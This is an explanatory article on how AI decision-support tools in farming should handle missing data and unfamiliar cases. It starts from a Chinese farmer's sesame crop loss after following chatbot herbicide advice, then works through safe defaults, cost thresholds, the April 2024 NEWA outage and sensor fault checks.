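# Missing data and unfamiliar cases in AI decision support for farming: abstention, escalation and safe defaults

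## Farm decisions, missing information and unfamiliar cases

A decision support system in farming is software that turns data about a farm into a recommendation, an alert or an automatic action. It may tell a grower to spray a block of potatoes, flag a cow that is going lame, or open an irrigation valve with nobody present. The data always have gaps, because probes fail, phones lose signal and farmers leave things out. Sooner or later, a field will also have a disease or a crop that the software's training data barely cover. The designer has to decide in advance what the software does in these cases. If it gives a confident answer anyway, with no warning, that is a silent failure. In July 2026, a silent failure caused a farmer in eastern China to lose his sesame crop.

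### The Chuzhou sesame loss

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer from Chuzhou in Anhui province, had used a chatbot for about a year. He asked it when to sow, spray and fertilise, and because the answers worked, he gradually stopped checking them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, on 10 July he asked about weeds in his rice, then about clearing weeds and insects from his sesame at the same time, and then said he wanted to spray by drone. The chatbot gave him a complete plan for aerial spraying with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole field, 150 mu or about 10 hectares. By the next day both the weeds and the sesame seedlings were dying, the seedlings faster. Chinese media put the loss at about 150,000 yuan.

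The story came out in August, and much of the English-language coverage took it from the Taiwanese outlet CTWANT. The chemical names did not survive the trip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, which relied on a machine translation, has the herbicides as "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether". In IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* they are "flupyridine" and "flufenazate". A farmer who wanted to avoid Wu's mistake could not find any of these on a label. (CTWANT was not the only route: The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) credits China Press.)

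The most direct account is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a copy of a story by the Chinese outlet Lizhi News, whose reporter read the chat log. The herbicides were haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen. Haloxyfop kills grasses and largely spares broadleaf plants, so it was a reasonable suggestion. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant that, unlike soybean, does not tolerate it.

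Whether a herbicide is safe depends on the product, the crop and the application method together. Pesticide dealers near Wu told the reporter that fomesafen is for soybean fields and must not go on sesame. An agricultural technician said that some other crops can tolerate it, but only if the farmer directs the spray at the weeds, and that spraying a whole field will kill the crop. Six days later, IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reduced this to a rule that the product is for soybean only. The technician's account fits the results of Texas field trials from 2006 to 2010 that Grichar, Dotray and Langham report in *Sesame (Sesamum indicum) Response to Postemergence-directed Herbicide Applications*. They directed various herbicides at standing sesame and saw the most injury when the spray covered 15 cm of the main stem, whereas a drone wets the plant from the top down.

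Wu had named his crop and his method, but the chatbot lacked a trustworthy record of which herbicides sesame can survive. The company's customer service told the reporter that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. Nobody has published the exact cause of the error, but the state of knowledge about sesame makes it less surprising. In *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024) surveyed China's main sesame areas and counted 86 weed species and 15 herbicides in use. They describe broadleaf weeds as a widespread problem, and blame thin research and a serious shortage of suitable products. In the United States, Texas A&M (2022) listed five labelled active ingredients for sesame, not counting those used to clear the ground before planting. The right reply to Wu may well have been that no available product would do what he wanted when sprayed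 from the air.

The chat page did carry a warning, in small print at the top, that AI output may contain errors and that users should verify it. Wu said he had never noticed it. Even if he had, it would not have helped him identify which answer to distrust, because the warning never changed and had also appeared above a year of good answers.

### Four kinds of system

Wu used a conversational adviser, one of four broad kinds of farm system. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes another adviser, which answers farmers' questions in Bengali. Forecast models turn weather and field readings into alerts, such as a warning to potato growers that the coming nights will favour late blight. Image classifiers take a photograph, say of a spotted leaf, and return the name of a disease. The fourth kind is machines that act, such as milking robots.

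For safety purposes, a milking robot differs from a chatbot in how much stands between a wrong output and the animal or the field. van Mourik, van der Tol and colleagues (2021), in *Systems and control methods for operational management support in agricultural production systems*, sort farms by this. In traditional farming, people do everything by hand and eye. Under manual control, they have pumps and perhaps sensors but make every decision. Under supervised control, the farmer sets a target, such as a level of soil water, and a controller maintains it. Under automatic control, the control loop runs without the farmer, although van Mourik and colleagues note that many such systems still let the farmer overrule them or change the settings. An adviser like Wu's leaves a person in the loop, but this offers less protection once that person has stopped checking after a year of good answers.

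The same overview gives a compact way to see where information enters. It describes a farm process by the equation

dx/dt = f(x, u, ε, θ, t)

Here x is the state of the system (soil water, for example), u is what the farmer controls (irrigation), ε is what the farmer can't control (rain, sunshine), θ is a set of fixed parameters such as how fast this soil drains, and t is time, which lets the response change as a crop develops. The function f describes how all of these together change x. A forecast also needs a starting value for x, which comes from observation. Prediction runs the equation forward from that value, and a control algorithm picks the u that gives the best predicted result. An error in the first reading therefore affects both the forecast and the irrigation decision.

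In these terms, information is missing when the system does not know one of the quantities inside the brackets, and a case is unfamiliar when f itself does not describe the field. The distinction matters because a new sensor can supply a missing quantity but cannot make f fit the field. It is not perfectly sharp, since an unusual crop variety is a missing value for a model with a slot for variety and an unfamiliar case for a model without one. But it is clear enough to be useful, and it also applies to image classifiers, where a blurred photograph is a case of missing information and a disease absent from the training set is an unfamiliar case.

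### How information fails

Sometimes a value is missing because nobody supplied it. Farmers do not know what the software needs, and may leave out the crop from a question that seems complete to them. In *KrishokTech*, if a treatment request doesn't name a crop, the system asks for it before looking anything up. A checklist in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) suggests what else makes farm advice specific: a named place, a time window, a quantity, and the conditions under which the advice applies.

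Other omissions are harder to foresee. The herbicide fomesafen lingers in soil, and 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official guidance for Heilongjiang province, warns farmers not to plant maize, rice, sunflower, potato and several other crops for a year after a high dose. Someone who asks a chatbot what to sow in such a field may not think to mention last year's spraying, which a photograph or weather feed won't show. Wu may face this problem when he chooses his next crop.

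A value can also be lost before it reaches the software, because a battery died or a link dropped. This is the easiest failure to catch, since an expected number is missing. It is harder to catch when a program fills the gap with a zero, because missing rain gauge readings in July then look like a dry month.

An input is stale if it was correct when it was measured but is now too old for the decision. How quickly an input goes stale depends on what it describes. A soil map may be usable for decades and a soil-moisture reading for a day or two, but an early-morning wind reading is too old to guide spraying at noon.

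The most dangerous values are wrong but plausible, and the Chuzhou reporting contains one. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the area of Wu's field in its title as 150 acres instead of 150 mu. An acre is about six mu, so the title overstates the area about sixfold. A check that rejects impossible farm sizes would accept the figure, because a 150-acre field is plausible. A program that used it to calculate how much chemical to buy would order about six times the amount needed.

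### How a case is unfamiliar

An unfamiliar case, called an out-of-distribution case in the technical literature, is an input that differs from the training data in a way that makes the model's answer unreliable. The difference can be modest. A classifier may accurately identify a wheat rust in photographs taken at noon on a research station but fail to identify the same rust when a dusty leaf is photographed at dusk through a cracked phone lens.

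An unknown disease or crop poses a different problem because the correct answer is not among the model's options. A standard classifier for ten tomato diseases divides all its probability among those ten, whatever the photograph shows. If the plant has an eleventh disease, the classifier still outputs one of the ten, possibly with high confidence.

Wu's question seems closest to a third possibility, an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. Sesame is an old crop, drones spray fields all over China, and fomesafen is a standard soybean product. Checking each one separately would have revealed no problem, because the harm came from combining them.

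A whole season can also fall outside the record. If a disease model has learned from twenty springs and this spring is warmer and wetter than all of them, its forecast is a guess even if every reading is accurate. The type of model makes some difference. Van Mourik and colleagues distinguish models built from biological, chemical or physical principles from descriptive models, such as neural networks, which fit data without those principles. Descriptive models have little basis for forecasts outside the range of their data, and models built on principles have somewhat more, although their parameters were still estimated from data for ordinary years.

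The farmer cannot see any of this in the output. The checklist in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* counts a statement as specific if it bears directly on a decision and meets at least two of six conditions, such as naming the crop or giving a measurable amount. The Chuzhou plan would probably have passed, but detail makes advice usable whether or not the advice is correct.

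### Five possible responses

Suppose a tomato grower's software advises on drip irrigation, and the soil probe in one block stopped reporting two days ago. The grower wants to know whether to run the line tonight. The software can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the software does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the value | Works out tonight's soil moisture from the last reading and two days of weather, then recommends as usual | A sound model and current weather data |
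| Ask | Asks the grower to dig down a hand's depth and report whether the soil is damp | Somebody in the field who can tell |
| Abstain | Gives no recommendation for this block, and gives the reason | A grower able to decide unaided |
| Escalate | Sends the question and the last readings to an irrigation adviser | An adviser who replies before the plants suffer |
| Apply a default | Recommends a short fixed watering | Earlier work on which fixed action does least harm |

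Estimating a missing value goes by the name of imputation. Abstention means declining to give a recommendation for a particular case, and escalation means passing the case to a person who can decide it. People often run asking and escalating together, but a grower who answers a question supplies one fact and the software still decides, whereas an adviser who receives the case takes over the decision. A safe default is the action, chosen in advance, whose expected harm is lowest when the system cannot judge the case. (A badly chosen default can cost as much as a bad recommendation.)

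If the software operates the valve itself, without a grower, abstaining is no longer a separate option, because the valve is either open or shut even when the software makes no decision. The valve's position is then a default, possibly one that nobody chose.

Wu's question rules out different responses. The chatbot could not have estimated the answer, because averaging over similar crops cannot establish that sesame survives fomesafen. Asking for the crop would not have helped either, because he had already given it. The remaining options were to decline to name a product, advise him not to spray until someone had checked, or refer him to a person. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao, which most reports leave unnamed, and describes a service it could have referred him to, Anhui's 12316 telephone line, where agricultural technicians answer questions about pesticides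 and crop disease. Townships also have their own technicians who will visit a field. Wu told the reporter that a single sentence urging him to be careful would have been enough to stop him.

Research on farm chatbots has so far formalised only some of these options. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark based on real consultations with agricultural experts, lets a model either ask for clarification or respond at each turn. *KrishokTech* adds a request for confirmation when the text names one crop and the photograph shows another, and it omits any dosage that its sources do not support.

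Agronomists dealt with missing information long before software existed, and the 黑龙江省农业农村厅 guidance gives a good example. Growers who raise vegetable seedlings under cover often bring in soil from a field. If they can't establish which herbicides were used there, the guidance tells them to collect the soil early and grow test seedlings in it indoors. This takes extra time, but growers don't have to guess the soil's history or reject it untested.

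### Why farming makes this hard

Farmers often have little time to decide. Spraying needs a dry, calm spell while the weeds are still small, and the next such spell may be a week off. If a question goes to an adviser on Friday evening and the answer arrives on Monday, the farmer can miss the chance to spray, so a response that looks cautious may amount to a decision not to treat.

Fields also differ more than most training sets allow for. van Mourik and colleagues list weather, soil, disease load and the physical condition of crops and animals among the factors that make it hard to say how much input a farm needs. A model fitted in one district will be used on different soil in the next. Unfamiliar cases are therefore part of ordinary use for a farm system, and a designer who treats them as rare will plan for too few.

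Labelled examples are scarce because an expert has to name the disease in each photograph used to train a classifier, and the rare diseases that most need recognising have the fewest photographs. Minor crops have little written material as well. For example, there is little research on weeds in sesame. Tests can also be small. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a chatbot for smallholders and includes questions with details left out, compares the chatbot with ChatGPT and the rule-based irrigation tool CROPWAT on 20 queries. That is enough to show that a feature can work, but too few to estimate how often it fails.

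Feedback also comes slowly. The effect of irrigation on growth may take days or weeks to appear, as van Mourik and colleagues point out, and by then rain and heat have also affected the crop. Damage from a herbicide residue may show up only in the following year's crop. If a farmer makes a decision once each spring, a decade gives them ten chances to learn whether the software's advice on it is good. Wu's feedback was unusually fast, but it still came too late to save anything. His year of good answers on when to sow, spray and fertilise was real but weak evidence that the answers on which herbicides sesame can survive would also be good.

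Farmers tend to deal with uncertainty by using more water, fertiliser or pesticide than the crop needs. van Mourik and colleagues observe that the easiest way to lower the risk of losing a crop is to raise the dose of pesticide or fertiliser a little, and they cite an estimate that irrigation worldwide is only 37% efficient, with the rest of the water going to runoff and drainage. When a system declines to answer, the farmer still has to act and falls back on this habit, so abstention has to be judged against what he will then do.

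## Choosing the safe default for each decision

For Wu, the farmer who lost his sesame, the safe default was to leave the drone on the ground. His weeds would have grown for another week or so, but he would still have had a crop. When software cannot judge a case, doing nothing is the wrong default for many other farm decisions, because something already threatens the crop or the animal and the farmer has to act to protect it.

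### When doing nothing costs more

Apple scab is a fungal disease that survives the winter in fallen leaves. Spring rain releases its spores, which infect new growth if the tree stays wet long enough. Growers apply a protectant fungicide, which has to be on the leaf before the spores arrive. *VT Apple IPM* (May 2021), a University of Vermont bulletin for fruit growers, described a week of small showers, none of which counted as a major infection event in the forecasting model. Together they could still cause a sizable infection, because wet hours add up when the dry spells between them are shorter than 24 hours. A grower who waited for the model's display to turn from green to red could have applied the fungicide too late, especially in an orchard that takes a day to spray.

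Skipping sprays can also cost growers money the following year. Bradshaw, Pelletier and colleagues (2024), in *2024 Vermont Tree Fruit Report*, describe growers who cut back on sprays after a freeze took much of their crop. They fell behind, late-season scab was severe, and many orchards entered winter with enough of the scab fungus to threaten the 2025 season.

That freeze came on 25 and 26 April, and one orchard lost 75% of its crop. If the thermometer behind a frost alarm fails on such a night, the alarm should sound. A false alarm means an hour's lost sleep while the grower checks another thermometer, but if the alarm stays quiet, he will sleep on, assuming the crop is safe. The alarm's temperature setting also needs a safe default, because nobody knows exactly how much cold the buds can take. The University of Maine Cooperative Extension's *Tree Fruit Newsletter* (2024) gives ranges,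 depending on year and variety, for the temperature that kills half the flowers: 21.7 to 25.0°F at the early pink stage and 24.4 to 27.7°F at full bloom. Software that does not know the bud stage should therefore work from 27.7°F and sound the alarm well above it, since that temperature can already kill half the flowers.

The safe default for irrigation depends on the crop. Leaving a valve shut for a day does little harm to an established vineyard but can kill lettuce seedlings in trays on a hot afternoon.

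### Drawing up a default

The designer does this work before the season, with an agronomist or a vet, and separately for each decision. It begins with a list of the actions open to the farmer, including the partial ones that are easy to forget, such as treating only the worst block or sending someone to look. Against these go the states of the world that the missing information would have told apart. For a scab spray with the weather data gone, there are two, and the costs might look like this (the numbers are illustrative, in dollars an acre):

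| | Infection would occur | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Spray a protectant | $40 | $40 |
| Wait | $600 | $0 |

Next, the designer marks which choices the farmer cannot undo. A farmer cannot remove herbicide from sesame plants after spraying them. Waiting to spray for scab is partly reversible, because some fungicides still work for a short time after infection begins. If the farmer can correct a mistake the next day, the table should count only the loss from one day's delay.

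Someone other than the grower may bear the harm. Spray can drift onto a neighbour's field, residues can reach consumers, and insecticides can kill bees. Those affected have no say in the default, so the designer has to add their losses to the cost of acting in the table. If the $40 spray does $20 of harm to others, its total cost is $60. This works for harms that someone can price. Legal limits, such as the minimum number of days between the last spray and harvest, should be separate rules that the default may not break.

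It is easy to overlook that the default also needs data. Captan is a common protectant against apple scab, but Red Tomato's *Eco Apple Quick Guide V 10.9* (2026) tells growers not to use it within 10 days of an oil application, and growers spray oil on apple trees in early spring. If the spray records are missing, the software cannot safely default to captan without first asking about oil applications.

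The last entry is how long the default may run, which can matter as much as the action itself.

### The expected-cost rule

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting avoids, and p the probability that the harm would come if the farmer did nothing. Waiting costs p × L on average, and acting costs C. So the farmer should act when

p > C / L

If spraying costs $40 an acre and an untreated outbreak causes a $600 loss, the threshold for spraying is a 6.7% chance of an outbreak (40/600). Suppose there are no current data, only a record of how often the disease reached damaging levels in past seasons. If that rate is 30%, waiting costs an average of $180 an acre, more than the $40 spray, so the default is to spray. If it is 2%, waiting costs $12, so the default is to wait.

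L is the loss that treatment prevents, which is less than the full loss if the treatment is imperfect. A spray that prevents 80% of a $600 loss saves $480, which raises the threshold to 8.3%.

Fabre, Plantegenest and Yuen (2007), in *Financial benefit of using crop protection decision rules over systematic spraying strategies*, derive a slightly more careful version. They allow for the fact that a pest does some damage even in fields where treatment would not pay. If those fields lose Cmin on average, the badly affected fields lose Cmax, and treatment costs Ctrt, then a farmer without current information should always spray when the share of badly affected fields exceeds

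β = (Ctrt − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

and otherwise never spray. For barley yellow dwarf virus, a disease that aphids carry, they express all three costs as kilograms of grain per hectare: 500 for the insecticide, 122 in mild fields and 2,120 in bad ones. That gives 378/1,998, or 19%. Across the oilseed rape, sunflower, barley, oat and wheat examples in the same table, β runs from 19% to 36%. These thresholds are several times higher than the 6.7% above, so a default that suits an orchard could be wasteful in a field of wheat.

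For apples, published spraying costs are easier to find than published disease losses. Penn State Extension's *Estimated costs for a mature apple orchard in a crop loss year* puts fungicide at $20 an acre per application and labour at $20 an hour. At half an hour an acre, the time the same budget allows for a herbicide pass, a spray costs $30 before fuel and machinery. A teaching simulation from the American Phytopathological Society charges $122.40 for the product in eight protectant sprays and $360 for applying them, or about $60 a spray. The simulated acre earned about $4,785, so the $600 loss would be an eighth of its revenue. Replacing the illustrative $40 cost with $30 or $60 gives a threshold of 5% or 10%. Spraying is still justified for the disease with a 30% chance of occurring but not for the one with a 2% chance, so these two decisions don't require a better cost estimate.

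Farmers often do a related calculation. Darren Bond, a provincial farm management specialist quoted in the Manitoba Co-operator, divides the cost of treatment by the price per bushel to get the yield the treatment has to save. At $60 a spray and the simulation's price of $6 a bushel, that is 10 bushels an acre. But this calculation leaves out the chance that the disease never comes. If that chance is 70%, the spray has to save about 33 bushels an acre in the years when the disease does come.

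The probability used in this arithmetic needs careful thought. Hughes and Burnett (2015), in *Integrating experience, evidence and expertise in the crop protection decision process*, also start from how common the disease is, and note that someone must first decide which population of fields to count. A national average may be a poor guide to a wet valley. The odds also depend on how much disease there was the year before. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Apple Scab Management* tells growers to assume elevated scab pressure after a year of high disease.

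When the main data source is missing, some evidence usually remains, and Hughes and Burnett use Bayes' rule to include it. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in fields that need treatment than in fields that don't. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For the disease with a 2% probability, a neighbour's report of a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds from 0.020 to 0.102, which is a probability of 9.3%. This is above the 6.7% threshold, so the default changes from waiting to spraying. The designer can work this out in advance and store the default as "wait, unless a neighbour has reported the symptom".

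Simulations by Fabre and colleagues also give some idea of how much a farmer loses by falling back on a default. Decision rules about as accurate as the existing ones seldom brought average costs below 70% of those of the better fixed strategy, so a good default is often not much more expensive than the model it replaces. The exception is a disease whose prevalence is close to β. Information is most valuable then, so the software should try hardest to obtain it, by asking the farmer or finding another station, before using a default.

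All of this assumes a farmer who cares only about the average result. Many also want to avoid a ruinous year, and Fabre and colleagues expect such farmers to lean towards a fixed strategy rather than a decision rule. The software may have the cost figures, but the farmer decides how much risk to take, so the default should be adjustable.

### When nobody can defend a probability

When a disease is new to a region, or the records are too sparse to estimate a rate, the designer can choose a default by minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. The regret of an action in a given state is how much worse it turns out than the best action for that state. The designer finds each action's largest possible regret and picks the action for which it is smallest.

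In the scab table, the largest regret from spraying is the $40 spent if no infection comes. The largest regret from waiting is $560, because an infection costs $600 and spraying would have cost $40. Minimax regret therefore favours spraying.

In general, with two actions and two states, the worst regret of acting is C and the worst regret of waiting is L − C. Acting has the smaller worst regret when C < L − C, or C/L < 1/2. The expected-cost rule gives the same condition when p = 50%, so minimax regret in effect assumes a 50% probability, which is far too high for most pests. With the 2% disease, a grower following minimax regret would spend $2,000 an acre over 50 seasons to prevent one $600 loss.

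The method is also sensitive to which states the designer includes in the table. Suppose the designer adds a state in which there is no infection and the spray drifts onto an organic neighbour's crop, causing $5,000 of damage. The worst regret of spraying is now $5,040, so the method favours waiting, however unlikely the drift is.

For these reasons it is better to ask first whether the probability is needed. With a threshold of 6.7%, the agronomist only has to say whether the disease does serious damage in more than about one season in fifteen, and he can often answer that with confidence even when the records are poor. If he can't, minimax regret is a reasonable fallback.

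Minimising the worst regret works well for Wu's question, because nobody could have given him a defensible probability that sesame would survive that mixture. Suppose another week of weeds would have cost him 15,000 yuan (again an illustrative figure), against the reported loss of 150,000. The worst regret is then 15,000 yuan for waiting and 135,000 for spraying. Under the expected-cost rule, he would have sprayed only if he was more than 90% sure that the sesame would live. Under both methods, Wu would not spray and the apple grower would.

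### The NEWA outage of April 2024

Many American fruit growers time their sprays using the Network for Environment and Weather Applications (NEWA), a Cornell University service. Hudson Valley Farm Hub's *Weather Data for Farmers* describes a network of about a thousand weather stations in about 26 states. NEWA combines their readings with federal weather data. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *NEWA—Network for Environment and Weather Applications* reports that the service uses this data to run 30 pest and crop tools. NEWA's scab model estimates how many of the season's spores are mature and lists the wet periods in which they could cause infection.

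At about 9 am on 15 April 2024, a cooling fault hit a National Weather Service data centre in College Park, Maryland. Herzmann, whose weather archive in Iowa had lost several data feeds, logged the outage in *15 April NWS Website Outage* (2024). On 17 and 18 April there was still no estimate of when service would return. The National Weather Service announced the restoration in *CP Data Center Recovery* (2024) late on the evening of 23 April, Eastern time, almost nine days after the fault.

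NEWA depended on that data centre to process its readings, so it could not import data from any station. Even growers with a working station in their orchard got no forecast from NEWA. The buds had only just opened, with McIntosh trees at the University of Vermont's research orchard reaching green tip, the stage at which the first leaf tissue shows, on 13 April.

Terence Bradshaw, the university's fruit specialist, gave growers rules of thumb in *VT Apple IPM*. He told them to assume that every orchard, except perhaps those on the coolest inland and upland sites, was already in the accelerated phase of scab, when spores mature quickly. He therefore advised them to keep their trees covered with a protectant before every rain, mancozeb for most growers and sulfur for organic ones. Anyone who doubted their coverage going into a wet spell was advised to add a fungicide that works after infection.

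This default is well made because it replaces the missing spore maturity value with a pessimistic one and ties the action to rain, which growers can still anticipate. Seven years earlier, when heavy traffic kept users out of the site, Bradshaw (2017) took the same approach in *NEWA models*, telling growers to stay covered unless the forecast was dry.

The default to spray also applied only to scab. In the same week and the same orchards, the safe default for aphids was to leave them alone. In the 2024 message, Bradshaw mentioned a grower who had sent him pictures of aphids on apple buds, and he advised waiting and watching. An insecticide so early in the year would kill the predators that keep aphids and mites down, which could leave the grower with pests all season.

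A rule tied to rain needs a forecast, and the same fault also interrupted some forecasts. OptiRTC (2024), a company that uses weather forecasts to control stormwater equipment, reported on 19 April that some of its systems had moved to their failsafe positions because they had no up-to-date forecast. A designer should check that the trigger for a default does not depend on the same data centre as the model the default replaces.

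In hindsight, the sprays that growers applied that week probably prevented very little scab. Bradshaw, Pelletier and colleagues list infection periods on 10–14 April and from 27 April to 2 May, with none during the outage. On 24 April, with NEWA running again, the University of Vermont's *VT Apple IPM* (2024) described orchards as only then entering the accelerated phase, so the pessimistic assumption had placed that phase some days too early. But growers could not have known that this was the longest gap of the season. Bradshaw, Pelletier and colleagues list nine infection periods in about six weeks, and an outage of the same length three weeks later would have covered three of them. The previous year had also been wet, so there was plenty of fungus in the leaf litter. Given what people knew at the time, spending a few tens of dollars an acre on sprays was sensible.

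Growers will need such a default again. The Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *24 Jun NWS Data Outage* records another failure at College Park two months later, which lasted about three days. Funding lapses can also interrupt data. In April 2025, several of the regional climate centres that supply weather data went offline when their federal funding lapsed (WCMU, 2025). The north-eastern centre at Cornell, which supplies NEWA, stayed open but faced a funding deadline in two months. The others were back within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Weather Analysis Sites Restored After Funding Lapse* (2025).

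### How long a default may run

Bradshaw's rule was suitable for nine days but would be a poor way to run an orchard for a whole season. It amounts to what the University of Vermont's *VT Apple IPM* (2022) calls "old IPM", in which growers covered the whole orchard with fungicide as a precaution, without trying to predict infections.

The first drawback of spraying weekly by default is the expense. Weekly sprays from green tip to a mid-September harvest come to 22. At the simulation's $60 each, they would cost about $1,300 an acre, which is more than a quarter of the simulated revenue and nearly three times the cost of the simulation's eight-spray programme. SARE's *Final Report for ANE96-030* describes four New Jersey tomato growers who followed disease forecasts in 1998 and used, on average, 61% less fungicide than a weekly schedule would have required. The sample is small, and these growers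 had chosen to follow the forecasts and keep records.

Residues set a firmer limit on the default. Utah State University Extension's *Apple fungicides 2024* (2024) lists a 77-day wait between the last mancozeb spray and harvest. For apples picked on 15 September, the default therefore can't include mancozeb after 30 June. Captan has no such wait, so the software could switch to it in summer, well after the spring oil sprays.

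Spraying by default can also lead to resistance over time. Fungi seldom become resistant to mancozeb and captan, which attack them in several ways at once. Many newer fungicides block a single process, and one mutation may be enough to overcome them, so guides restrict their use. The BC Tree Fruit Production Guide allows only two sprays a season from one such group, and Virginia Tech notes a limit of three a year for a newer scab product. If a default called for one of these fungicides before every rain, a wet fortnight could use up the year's allowance. Bradshaw's version reserved the after-infection products, which belong to a single-process group, for cases where coverage was in doubt.

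Hughes and Burnett observe that one farmer's contribution to fungicide resistance may seem negligible beside everyone else's, which gives the farmer little reason to use less fungicide. Software changes this somewhat, because a default sent to every grower in a network affects fungicide use across the whole region. Whoever writes the default can limit that use in a way that no single grower can.

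So each default needs a stopping condition. The scab rule could end after a set number of sprays, at a given crop stage or when the data return, whichever comes first. If the rule reaches the spray or crop-stage limit while the data are still missing, the software should pass the case to a person, because by then neither continuing nor stopping is safe.

The point at which data counts as restored needs a careful definition, because a website that loads again may still give wrong answers. The scab model estimates spore maturity by adding up daily warmth. If nine days are missing and nobody fills them in, the model underestimates maturity when it restarts and gives a false all-clear. A similar error had already occurred in 2021, when faulty incoming data threw off the count at some stations until NEWA's operators fixed it. OptiRTC's equipment returned to automatic operation only after every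 affected site had received an updated forecast, and the company kept watching in case the problem recurred.

Some defaults are safe early in the season but unsafe later. When a user does not enter a green tip date, NEWA estimates one from accumulated warmth. In 2022 the estimate for the University of Vermont's orchard was about six days early. An early date makes the model predict spores sooner, which is safe in April. In late May it also makes the model predict too soon that the spores have run out, and a grower who trusts it may stop spraying with several days of risk left.

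### Defaults for common decisions

The scab and aphid rows below follow Bradshaw's advice. The other rows apply the same procedure to different decisions, and an adviser who knows the local crops and rules would need to check them before use.

| Decision and gap | Default | Reason | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple scab in spring, weather data lost | Protectant before each rain | A spray costs far less than an infection that carries over to next year | The missing days are filled in, or the label limit arrives |
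| Disease that is damaging in 2% of seasons, no current data | Do not spray; inspect weekly | Expected loss of $12 an acre against a $40 spray | Symptoms appear on the farm or nearby |
| Aphids on early apple buds, no counts | Wait and watch | Insecticide kills the predators and brings more pests later | Counts show damaging numbers |
| Herbicide, crop tolerance not established | Do not spray | A dead crop is permanent; weeds can usually wait a few days | The label or a technician confirms that it is safe |
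| Any spray, wind reading out of date | Wait for a new reading | Drift harms neighbours who had no say | A current reading is within limits |
| Frost alarm, thermometer silent | Sound the alarm | An hour's sleep against most of a year's crop | Someone reads another thermometer |
| Established tomatoes on drip, soil probe silent | Short fixed watering | Wastes little water and prevents severe stress | After two or three days, when someone must dig and look |
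| Seedlings in trays on a hot day, moisture reading lost | Water at the usual times | Seedlings can die within a day | Someone checks the trays that evening |
| Cow close to calving, collar signal lost | Alert the stockman to go and look | A wasted walk against a dead calf | He has seen the cow; repeat until the signal returns |

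## Handling missing, stale and faulty measurements

Software should use a default only when nothing better is available. When a thermometer fails, another one a few kilometres away is usually still working, and software that uses those readings instead can often keep giving useful advice. To do this safely, it has to detect the fault, record the value as missing, choose a substitute, allow for the substitute's extra error and stop using the substitute after a set time.

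### Detecting the fault

A faulty sensor is harder to detect than a dead one because it keeps sending readings. Virginia Tech's *Service/Fix Your Weather Station or Buy a New One* warned fruit growers that some weather stations might have worked badly in 2021 because of a faulty sensor for leaf wetness, temperature or rain. It recommends servicing a station every five years and whenever the grower doubts the data. A grower who has no reason to doubt the data won't check it, so the software should check every reading as it arrives.

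The simplest test is a range check, which rejects implausible values. Fixed limits will catch a humidity of 140%. To catch 20°F on a July afternoon, the designer needs limits for the time of year, calculated from the station's own records. A rate-of-change check compares consecutive readings. It can catch a drop from 60°F to 38°F and back within half an hour, which would pass a range check in April, because air rarely cools and warms that fast.

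A stuck-value check looks for a reading that has stayed the same for too long, and the time limit has to suit the sensor. An air temperature that stays the same to a tenth of a degree for six hours suggests a fault, but a rain gauge can correctly report zero for three weeks, and humidity can stay at 100% through a foggy night.

The software can also compare neighbouring stations. A station in a valley may always run 3°F colder than one on the ridge, so the software should store the usual difference and flag any departure from it. This comparison works better for temperature than for rain, because a summer storm can soak one farm and miss the next. Mapping the readings reveals the same faults. Oregon State University runs free pest and disease models for farmers, and the Oregon IPM Center's *What's New (2010-2015)* explains that a station whose siting or calibration differs from its neighbours'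 can appear as a bull's-eye on a map of accumulated warmth.

All of these checks sometimes reject a true reading. A range check, for example, can mistake a record frost for a fault. The software should therefore keep flagged values on file, and it should sound a frost alarm for a suspiciously low temperature rather than discard the reading.

A stale reading can pass all of these checks, so the software needs the time of measurement as well as the time of arrival. A radio link that reconnects after two days may deliver the old readings at once. A rough age limit is the largest acceptable error divided by how fast the quantity can change. If tomatoes use 7 mm of water a day and an error of 10 mm is acceptable for the irrigation decision, a soil-moisture reading is usable for about a day and a half.

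Some services also score whole stations. *USPest.org Applications Programming Interface (API) for degree-day and hourly weather model products* (Upper and Coop, 2024), the programmers' guide to the Oregon system, describes a tool for picking a station that by default hides any with a quality score below 75% over the past 120 days. The score is useful for choosing a station, but it does not guarantee that tonight's data will be complete. A station that has lost only nine of the 2,880 hours in 120 days has still reported 99.7% of the time, yet nine missing hours are enough to hide an apple scab infection.

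### Recording the value as missing

Many data formats use an ordinary-looking number to mean "missing". *AgroBench* (2026), a satellite and weather dataset for predicting crop yields, uses −9999 where clouds blocked the view of the optical satellite Sentinel-2. About 12.2% of its Sentinel-2 observations have this value. In a weather format documented by AMRDC (2021), a wind direction of 999 means the wind is variable if another field marks it as variable, and otherwise means the direction is missing.

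These codes do little harm if the program that reads the file is written to recognize them. If it isn't, an average of nine ordinary values and one −9999 will be so absurd that somebody will notice. A check for whether a value is below some threshold is more dangerous, because −9999 will pass and the result will look normal.

So the software should store "missing" as a separate state that no calculation can treat as a number. In Upper and Coop's sample output, one day's rain is recorded as "M". The same line has temperatures, with a tag showing that a historical record supplied a substitute.

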